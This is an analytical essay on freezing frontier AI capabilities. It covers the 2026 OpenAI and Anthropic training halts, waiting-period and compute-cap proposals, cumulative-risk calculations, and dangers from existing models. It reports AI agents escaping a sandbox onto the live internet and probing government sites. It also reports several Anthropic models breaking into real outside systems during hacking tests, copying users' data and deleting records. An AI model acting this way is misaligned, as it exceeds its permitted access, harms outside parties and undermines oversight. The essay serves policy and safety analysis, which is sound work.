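For now, compute is probably the tighter constraint. As long as agents mainly carry out experiments that people have chosen, they let a company run more experiments, which makes chips scarcer. That could change if agents learn to judge which experiments are worth running.

### OpenAI's halts

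OpenAI stopped frontier training twice in 2026, first in July after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that OpenAI had moved resources toward safety. The improvements OpenAI made afterward were insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026).

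On September 20, during a training run, an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a way onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the halt to "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came within hours of a separate disclosure on September 25 about the company's agents behaving unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

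OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The wider halt lasted about six days if it began when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until October 23, when it said it had tightened security and barred the models from the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

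The September halt was short, but in one respect it covered more than a capability freeze would. AI research agents need tools to run code and start experiments, so OpenAI temporarily lost the use of its best ones as well as its training runs. The announced halt did not cover less capable models or the human staff, who could presumably keep working on new methods.

### Anthropic's postponement

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

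Existing Claude models stayed available. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models.

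Anthropic's six-week pause was close to a freeze on large pretraining runs, though the company didn't stop other capabilities research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been ready to spend the time on post-training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, an employee would probably expose it. Neither had evidence about the company's schedule. A published account of how Anthropic used its chips before and during the delay would show whether the pause changed its plans.

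Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the same six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both can be right, because a company's place in the race depends on when its next model is ready, while dangerous capabilities may arrive some generations later, by which time the company could have made up much of the lost time.

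A rough calculation shows how the effect of missing six weeks of training can shrink so much. Suppose capability is a running total of training, as in the tenfold-cut simulation, and the effective compute going into training grows 15-fold a year. A day of training a year from now would then add as much capability as 15 days today. Missing 42 days now would therefore lose as much capability as missing about three days (42 ÷ 15) a year from now.

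The calculation fails if progress comes in discrete steps. If post-training, new products and AI research agents all have to wait for the next pretrained model, they could each arrive almost six weeks late. Lifland thinks his figure is slightly too low. The figure also covers only the postponed run, and moving 100 skilled people to other work could matter more, at least while people still do most of the inventing.

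By comparison, six days with no research at all would delay everything by about six days. OpenAI's September halt did not stop all research, but it may have delayed dangerous capabilities as much as Anthropic's much longer postponement did.

### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts AI labor but not training. Amodei proposes a law that would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later models until 60 to 90 days after developing it. A government agency could lengthen the period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a detailed design. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, and may use that version only for safety testing until the period ends. It may keep training the same weights in the meantime, because a rule against that would encourage developers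 to save fewer versions for testing.

A 60-day wait adds less than 60 days to the time each new model takes, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But the delays accumulate. Suppose each generation takes 120 days of work at the speed of research on day zero, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company can use it. All these numbers are invented.

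| Generation | Finished with no wait | Finished with a 60-day wait | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Day 120 | Day 120 | None |
| 3 | Day 180 | Day 210 | 30 days |
| 4 | Day 210 | Day 270 | 60 days |
| 5 | Day 225 | Day 300 | 75 days |
| 6 | Day 232 | Day 330 | 98 days |

Without a wait, the later generations arrive a week or two apart. A 60-day wait means the company always works with a model at least 60 days old, which by then is several generations behind. This is why the AI Futures Project says such rules have the largest effect when takeoff is fast. They have little effect when AI contributes little to research.

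Lifland's results follow the same pattern. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work, a later milestone, by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait stayed in force throughout takeoff, it would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's simulation themselves with superintelligence as the milestone, and got a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. So the delay to the later milestones is roughly two to two and a half times the wait.

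### Capping research compute

Dean and Larsen propose restricting how companies use their chips instead. A company could use no more than 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research, which includes running experiments, training more capable models, generating or filtering data, and running AI agents to help with any of these. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", their term for a very rapid takeoff, by a year.

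The formula from the tenfold-cut simulation can be used to check this. Going from 66 percent, the share in the example of an unrestricted company, to 15 percent is a cut of a little over fourfold, which by that formula slows progress about threefold. The resulting delay depends heavily on how fast takeoff would have been. A threefold slowdown adds one year to a six-month takeoff and two years to a one-year takeoff.

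| Restriction | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI research fully automated | About 2 months | Lifland |
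| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work automated | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year | Dean and Larsen |

### How these estimates could mislead

Lifland and the other pair used the same simulation, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not the assumptions. Everyone behind the estimates also wants AI development to slow down or thinks it may need to. That could bias them toward showing that a tool works or toward showing that a company has offered too little.

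The most important assumption is that experiment compute limits research during takeoff. If AI labor could largely replace experiments, the same cap would delay progress less, because a few very good AI researchers might do well with 15 percent of the chips. A waiting period would delay progress more, because it holds back AI labor. A regulator who is unsure whether compute or AI labor is the main limit has a reason to use both the cap and the waiting period.

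The simulation also assumes smooth progress and full compliance. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, and the company presumably decides which ones do. A developer could also avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, each just short of a significant advance, unless the rule compared each one with the last model to complete its wait, as annawang's rule does.

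Finally, the simulation changes a lot between versions. The December 2025 update forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, partly because it lowered the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that point. An estimated delay is probably more reliable than a forecast date, because it is the difference between two runs of the same simulation. But it still depends on the estimated speedup from AI, which determines how much a waiting period achieves.

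### Which inputs a freeze has to cover

A limit on individual training runs restricts the input that the simulations suggest matters least over a few weeks. It is still necessary, because without it a company could use every new idea to train a stronger model at full scale. But it doesn't stop research, and the previous section showed that better algorithms weaken a fixed cap within a few years.

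To hold for longer, a freeze needs a limit on the total compute used for capabilities research. This limit would reduce both experiments and AI labor, so the regulator would not have to know which of the two was scarce. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a hard cap on total research compute the main limit and uses a cap on individual runs as a backstop against evasion.

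The total should be an absolute amount, not a percentage. A company limited to using 15 percent of its chips for research can double its research by doubling its chips, and would have good reason to do so if customers were paying for the other 85 percent. The amount should also be very small. By the formula above, cutting the research share from 66 percent to 1 percent would slow progress about 26-fold, although the formula shouldn't be trusted that far outside the cases it was based on.

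AI labor needs a separate rule because a company can get it from outside. Staff at one developer could use a rival's model for their research as ordinary customers, and the rival would record the work as permitted inference. Dean and Larsen list outside compute among the loopholes that worry them most. The regulator could ban anyone from using models above a set capability level for capabilities research, regardless of who owns the chips. elifland and romeo expect a compute cap to take effect immediately and limits on model use to matter more over time, which is another reason to have both.

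Human researchers are the hardest input to limit and probably the least important for a freeze of a year or two. They could still develop improvements that need almost no computing, which made up a quarter of Barnett's list. But they would find it much harder to confirm that a new method works at the frontier, because that takes the large experiments that a research cap prevents.

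## Does risk stop accumulating when capabilities stop rising?

Risk keeps accumulating under a capability freeze because the models that stay in service still have some chance of causing a catastrophe each month. A freeze can keep that monthly chance from rising, which greatly lowers the total risk over two or three years. The total will level off only if the monthly chance also falls fast enough.

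### Adding up the months

Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe during the period is then

*P* = 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>

When *H* is small, the probability is almost equal to *H*. An *H* of 0.05, for example, gives a probability of 4.9 percent. The difference grows as *H* does. An *H* of 1 gives 63 percent, and an *H* of 3 gives 95 percent.

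Suppose the hazard rate is 1 percent a month on the day a regulator has to decide what to do. The table shows three paths from that day, using illustrative numbers. The first is continued development, and the other two are freezes.

| Hazard rate after the decision | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | No end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 23% | 73% | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Stays at 1% a month | 11% | 21% | 70% | 100% |
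| Halves every year | 8% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

Over two years, most of the benefit comes from stopping the hazard from rising, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 73 to 21 percent. Making the hazard fall as well lowers it by only nine more points. Over ten years, the fall matters much more. Catastrophe becomes close to certain under a constant hazard if the freeze lasts long enough. If the hazard instead halves every year, each year adds half as much risk as the one before, so the cumulative hazard *H* never exceeds 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe never exceeds 16 percent.

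A falling hazard produces a ceiling like this only if it falls fast enough and keeps falling toward zero. If the rate dropped to a half of its starting value after one year, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the total risk would pass 40 percent within a century and eventually approach certainty. The total would also approach certainty if the rate fell quickly at first but then levelled off. For example, if the gap between the rate and a floor of 0.1 percent a month halved each year, the total would be 24 percent after ten years and 53 percent after fifty. Some floor seems likely, since nobody can take back published model weights.

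These calculations treat the hazard rate as known. Suppose the regulator thinks it equally likely that the frozen models pose a risk of 2 percent a month or none at all. The average is still 1 percent a month, but the total risk can never exceed 50 percent, because in half the cases waiting is harmless. Two years without a catastrophe would be mild evidence for the harmless case, lowering the probability of the dangerous case from 50 to 38 percent and the estimated rate from 1 percent a month to about 0.8. The regulator would not regain any of the allowance already spent, but each further month would use up less of the allowance.

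### The part of the risk that a freeze removes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the risk of being in a state from the risk of moving to a new one. Asteroid strikes are a state risk because the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A transition risk, which Bostrom called a step risk, comes from the change itself, however long people spend before or after it.

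Both kinds apply to AI. A model in service gives criminals a new opportunity to misuse it every month, and gives the model itself new opportunities to act against its developer's intentions. Training a stronger model is a transition, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Gan puts the two into one equation for the hazard rate:

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

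*F* is the capability of the best model. The first term, *h*, is the monthly hazard of operating a model that capable, and *k* is the hazard of each unit of capability gained. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. During a freeze, d*F*/d*t* is zero, so the second term disappears and λ equals *h*(*F*) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>.

A freeze should therefore lower the hazard rate on its first day and then keep it from rising. In Gan's baseline, where the two kinds of risk are equal at full speed, the rate would drop by half. If the illustrative rate of 1 percent a month fell to 0.5 percent and stayed there, the total risk over two years would be 11 percent instead of 21 percent.

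Real dangers do not always fit one category. When OpenAI's agent got onto the live internet during a training run in September 2026, the danger came from training a new model, but the same behavior in a released model would be a state risk. A freeze also permits small transitions, such as heavy fine-tuning or giving a model new tools. If these changes, or better algorithms, keep raising capability, *F* still rises gradually, and the hazard could keep rising as in the first row of the table, but more slowly.

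### How much of the allowance to hold back

If the allowance is already used up when a freeze begins, any remaining hazard will exceed it, so a freeze needs a reserve. The formula for *P* gives the size of that reserve. An allowance of 10 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105. If the hazard stays constant during the freeze, the freeze uses up the monthly rate multiplied by the number of months. If the hazard halves every year, the freeze uses up at most 17.3 times the starting monthly rate, even if it never ends. At a starting rate of 1 percent a month, that maximum is 0.173, which is more than the whole allowance. To keep an open-ended freeze of this kind within the allowance, the regulator would have to begin before the rate reached 0.6 percent a month, even if developers had not yet used any of the allowance.

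They would have used some of the allowance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hazard rate starts at 0.1 percent a month and doubles every six months, and that a freeze holds it at whatever level it has reached. The table shows how long a regulator with a 10 percent allowance could wait before freezing.

| Planned freeze | Latest start | Allowance spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze; developers use the whole allowance | Month 22 | 100% |
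| One year, constant hazard | Month 15 | 37% |
| Two years, constant hazard | Month 11 | 20% |
| Five years, constant hazard | Month 4 | 5% |
| No end date, hazard halving every year | Month 13 | 28% |

The regulator has to act early because risk keeps accumulating during a freeze. When the rate of risk doubles every six months, all the risk taken so far equals less than nine months at the current rate, so a nine-month freeze adds more risk than all the development before it. If the regulator waited until month 22 and then froze capabilities for a year, the total would reach 23 percent, more than twice what society had agreed to accept.

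The regulator could wait longer if the freeze also removed the transition risk. If the rate fell by half on the first day, a two-year freeze could start in month 15 instead of month 11, and a five-year freeze in month 9 instead of month 4.

All of this requires the regulator to choose the length of the freeze in advance or to be confident that the hazard will fall. Otherwise the reserve sets a deadline. At a hazard of 0.5 percent a month, a reserve of 6 percent runs out in a year, and the regulator must then order a full stop or justify extending the freeze. Even if the underlying estimates are uncertain, a regulator that states its reserve when announcing a freeze has at least said how much danger from existing models it is willing to accept.

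### A ceiling on the monthly rate

The other way to make a freeze consistent with a risk limit is to cap the rate of risk instead of the total. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk for a coming period, and the regulator would use a weighted average of their estimates.

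The group derived the 1 percent from a scenario in which AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group assumed that good regulation could cut that chance to around 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup> is 42 percent, so the arithmetic is roughly right.

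However, this period would last 18 months without regulation, and the ceiling is meant to extend it. The group thinks the United States could accept about a year of delay, which would bring the period to about 30 months. Over that time, three companies that each took a risk of 1 percent a month would produce a total risk of about 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require an average of a little under 0.6 percent a month per company.

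Total risk also depends on the number of companies, because each one gets its own 1 percent. With six companies instead of three, the 18-month figure would be 66 percent. A freeze that lets weaker companies catch up with the leader could raise the total in the same way, even if every company obeyed the ceiling.

The AI Futures Project describes 1 percent as the average, and would allow a higher maximum because the early months are probably safer. The total risk therefore can't be judged well from a ceiling alone. Gan calculates that a combined ceiling of 4.9 percent a month for three companies guarantees only that the total over 30 months stays below 77 percent. In one simulated policy that obeys this ceiling, the total is 8 percent, because the hazard is far below the limit until the last few months. Gan notes that limiting cumulative hazard would control the total probability directly.

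Another weakness of a fixed ceiling is that it lets risk keep accumulating throughout a freeze. Three companies that each stayed at exactly 1 percent a month would still comply after five years, when their total risk would be 84 percent. A regulator could fix this by lowering the ceiling on a schedule. If it began at 1 percent a month per company and halved every year, the total risk from three companies could never exceed about 40 percent. To limit the total to 10 percent, it would have to begin at 0.2 percent. Under a falling ceiling, companies would have to keep making their existing models safer to keep using them, which a constant ceiling doesn't require.

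A freeze may also leave a company above the ceiling. If operating its current models is already more dangerous than the rule allows, the company has to make them safer quickly or take them out of service.

### When standing still is the greater danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes an economic argument that stopping technological progress can even increase total risk. It first considers a world where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The risk taken at each level is then the hazard rate at that level multiplied by the time spent there, so moving faster reduces the risk at every level along the way.

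Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the hazard over all future time. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if this sum is finite, so the hazard must eventually fall toward zero quickly enough. If better technology makes it fall that way, faster progress brings safety sooner. If nothing ever does, a catastrophe is inevitable at any speed of progress. Permanent stagnation keeps the hazard at a constant positive level, so it makes catastrophe certain, as in the second row of the first table. They imagine returning the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again, and enough repetitions of the century would presumably end in disaster.

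They argue that the hazard eventually falls because safety is a luxury good. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a larger share of their consumption for protection. The hazard first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

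On those figures, the result implies little about a short halt. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, the world would need about 430 years to accumulate as much hazard as the growing economy does over all time. Halting all technology for ten years and then resuming would lower the chance of survival by only about 0.6 percentage points. The risk from a freeze of a year or two depends mainly on the hazard rate when it begins. If deployed AI models pose a risk of 1 percent a month, standing still for two years is very dangerous because that rate is high, not because of the effects of permanent stagnation.

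The conclusion also depends on all technologies speeding up or slowing down together, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge. In their counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time for unrelated reasons, such as better institutions. Catastrophe is then certain if technology grows faster than in proportion to time, but the total risk is finite if technology stays at its starting level. A capability freeze resembles this counterexample more than the main case, because it stops AI models from getting stronger while safety research, computer security and vaccine development continue.

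Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result changes again if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from having them. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who models progress as Russian roulette, with each new technology another pull of the trigger. Total risk then depends on how many technologies are developed, not on how quickly. They conclude that in this case "complete stagnation" is "always the safest path of all". *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a revised version of their paper, argues that stagnation is not perfectly safe if any risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero.

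The philosopher David Thorstad made three main objections to an earlier draft in this line of work, which began when *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2019) proposed that existential risk rises and then falls as an economy grows. First, the draft attributed the danger to consumption, whereas people who think existential risk is high mostly blame technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. Second, it assumed that moving workers and research into safety would make the world safer, but some safety technologies are themselves dangerous. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also direct one toward it. Third, it assumed that societies would spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather let the others pay.

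Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model withstands the criticism of the draft. It answers the first objection, since technology now raises the hazard directly. They concede much of the third, writing that bad enough policy could weaken or reverse their conclusion. That concession matters a great deal for AI, because a regulator considers a freeze when it expects companies and governments to take too much risk. If that expectation is right, the economic argument does not show that going faster is safer.

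### More time to learn, more time exposed

Gan's model fits a capability freeze better, because it can stop capability research while safety research goes on. If the frozen models start with a hazard of *w* a month, and safety research reduces it continuously at a rate of *m* a month, then a freeze of *D* months adds a cumulative hazard of

*w* × (1 − e<sup>−*mD*</sup>) / *m*

The total risk never exceeds *w*/*m*, however long the freeze lasts. It depends on how dangerous the models are at the start and how fast safety research makes them safer.

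In Gan's scenario, *m* depends on what happens to the company's compute. The table's last column applies those rates to the illustrative starting hazard of 1 percent a month.

| What the company does during the freeze | Hazard halves every | Total risk if the freeze never ends |
|---|---|---|
| Moves capability compute to safety research | 3.7 months | 5% |
| Keeps safety research at its usual 5% of compute | 8 months | 11% |
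| Gives all compute to customers | 16 months | 21% |
| Does safety research that achieves nothing | Never | 100% |

The third row corresponds to the AI Futures Project's simplest pause. Safety still improves because Gan assumes that half of normal learning, such as studying models already in use, needs no dedicated compute. Reserving every chip for customers makes the rule easier to enforce, but in this model it leaves about four times as much total risk as moving the research compute to safety.

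Nobody has measured any of these rates. Gan chose the usual rate, which removes 8.3 percent of the hazard each month, so that a year's pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent, matching the AI Futures Project's guesses. In the model, safety knowledge can reduce every kind of danger without limit. If some of the hazard cannot be removed, the totals in the first three rows would keep rising too.

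In Gan's analysis of a temporary freeze, another month of waiting adds *w* to the cumulative hazard but also produces knowledge that removes a fraction *m* of all the hazard still to come, *A*. The month is worth taking if *m* × *A* is greater than *w*. At the start of the 18-month takeoff, *A* is 1.386 and *w* is 0.00235, so a month of waiting lowers cumulative hazard by a net 0.117. From about month 16, waiting adds more hazard than it removes, because the current model has become dangerous and little of the takeoff remains for new knowledge to make safer.

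That reversal follows partly from the assumption that danger ends when the takeoff ends. If very capable models stay dangerous afterward, knowledge gained late also protects a long future, and a late freeze looks better. If safety research achieves nothing, then *m* is zero and waiting only adds exposure, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude for the case where everything stops.

Slowing down without stopping involves a similar trade-off. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper about rival labs, explains that each capability level arrives when more safety knowledge exists, but the lab spends more months at each level. Gan (2026) calculates how these effects balance in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research stretches the takeoff from 18 months to about 22. At one allocation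 in the scenario, moving a little compute from capability research to safety cuts the hazard 25 percent more than moving the same amount from customers. The only difference is that the first option slows capability research, so the extra time to learn lowers the hazard there by more than the extra exposure raises it. If safety research is useless, however, a rule that stretches the takeoff to 30 months raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

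The capability level at which a freeze begins matters even more than what the company does during the freeze. At the start of Gan's takeoff, operating the existing model is so safe that an endless freeze would add less than 3 percent risk in total, with safety research at its usual share. At the end of the takeoff, the hazard from operating the model is about 0.6 a month, so a freeze would carry a 44 percent chance of catastrophe in its first month. No reasonable reserve could cover that risk, and the regulator would have to order a full stop.

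## What happens to the danger from existing models during a freeze?

The danger from existing models would probably rise during the first months of a freeze, as more people gained access to models of that strength and learned to misuse them. After that it could fall, because defenders would be preparing for attacks by models that no longer got stronger. How far it fell would depend on the type of danger (cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control) and on whether the freeze covered every developer.

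### Harm that existing models have already done

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its models had broken into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. An outside firm had built the tests, in which a model tries to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes what followed.

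| Model | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the fictional target, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated companies' accounts, but stopped when it realized they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

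Anthropic first said the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model admitted it might do harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. None of the models hid its actions, worked with other copies or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. The company thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and the tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have.

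Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. During a freeze, models like these stay in use, along with any undiscovered faults.

### Users get better at misuse

People can do more harm with the same model as they learn how to use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only one that used its strongest models was a case of copying by a rival developer. In November 2025 Anthropic had described a suspected state-sponsored group whose attacks were largely automated. By September 2026 it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and some of the software for it was free to download. In one criminal operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organizations in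 about 34 hours.

We can't estimate a rate of learning from these cases, because Anthropic picked the most notable ones and some of the growth came from stronger models it released during the same months. But attackers can copy a working method without waiting for a new model. Defenders benefit from better technique too. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's sudden success at finding its own bugs to more capable models and to much better ways of steering them and filtering their output. Both sides could keep improving their technique during a freeze, and both could buy more inference if AI companies used their research chips to serve customers.

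### Open-weight models catch up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can strip out the safeguards. The danger during a freeze therefore depends heavily on how soon open-weight models match the frozen frontier.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly sold private model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading private model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

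Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day after that. During a freeze, the lag in days would keep growing between releases, even while followers were closing the gap in ability. The lag at release is more useful to a regulator, and for the flagship models that Raschka lists, it ranged from 64 to 175 days. If that pattern held, people could download a model as good as the best one on sale about two to six months after the original appeared. Companies may also have stronger private models, which would take longer to match.

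The lag in hacking ability is somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on single hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as private models released four to seven months earlier. Most open-weight models from 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index and tested the successor, GLM-5.3. On broader measures, Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.

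| What the test measures | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

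AISI describes the lag as preparation time, because defenders can use the best private models before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. While development continues, each new private model renews that head start. Under a freeze that lets followers catch up, defenders would lose it after roughly half a year and never get it back, but the attackers' models would then stop improving too. A regulator could preserve the head start by keeping open-weight developers below the frontier, but this would require cooperation from the governments of the countries where they are based, including China, home to several of the strongest.

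### Theft and developers outside the freeze

A thief could get a frontier model sooner than any follower could train one. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a foreign state. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a single cluster of a few chips can run one and that the top open models' weights take up only about a terabyte. Once someone has copied a model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

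Parrack argues that slowing development would give companies time to improve their security. A freeze would do the same, but it would also make stealing a model more valuable. A model stolen today falls behind the frontier within months, whereas one stolen on the first day of a freeze would remain among the best in the world until the freeze ended. Security therefore has to improve early, before thieves have had much time to try.

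Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic's misuse report attributes covert distillation campaigns since February to seven Chinese developers. The largest, by Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Its experiments also suggest that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, while the original model's safeguards do not carry over.

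The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A capability freeze might shorten that year a little because it keeps those models in service.

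After about a year, then, an American freeze would no longer limit the world's most dangerous capabilities. Chinese developers could move past the frozen level, and the regulator could not control the added risk. The AI Futures Project responds that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. It thinks an international agreement could provide years of extra time, and potentially decades.

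Parrack worries less about the lead because he estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. Even if Chinese models became equally good, American organizations could run far more copies of theirs and put several AI defenders against each attacker. But he is writing about a slowdown, in which American companies continue some research and use their extra chips to stay ahead. Under a freeze, companies would give up that research advantage and keep only the ability to run more copies. Those copies would help most with work that agents can do alone, such as searching code for flaws, though someone would still have to install the repairs.

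### Cyberattacks

In April 2026, Anthropic judged a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It limited access to a small group of major technology companies, hoping to give defenders time (Fortune, 2026). According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, more than 40 companies received free use worth $100 million in total. The limited release is a useful test of what defenders can do with a head start.

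Defenders found flaws very quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 22. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, which is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. This is probably the clearest measurement of defenders' improvement.

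Other projects were much slower. By Anthropic's count, as of May 22 it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, and to its knowledge they had patched 97, or 6 percent (Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low figure strange and complained that Anthropic would not release details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Many of the reports were presumably only weeks old, but at the average pace of the six weeks since the launch, patching the rest would take nearly two years. Anthropic says the limit is now how fast people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, and it has since offered $35 million in credits for open-source security work (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*).

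A patch protects users only after they install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. This method worked for six releases and cost about $1,000 each time. Faster patching can therefore briefly help attackers unless software makers also shorten the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it.

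By autumn 2026 attackers could download a model close to the restricted Mythos Preview. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers GLM-5.3 about as capable as Mythos Preview at hacking. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he wrote that society would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had been open in April. He expected more attacks, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he became less sure of his wording but largely stood by the judgment. The disclosures are mixed evidence, because each one means that a serious flaw existed but also that somebody reported it and a repair could begin.

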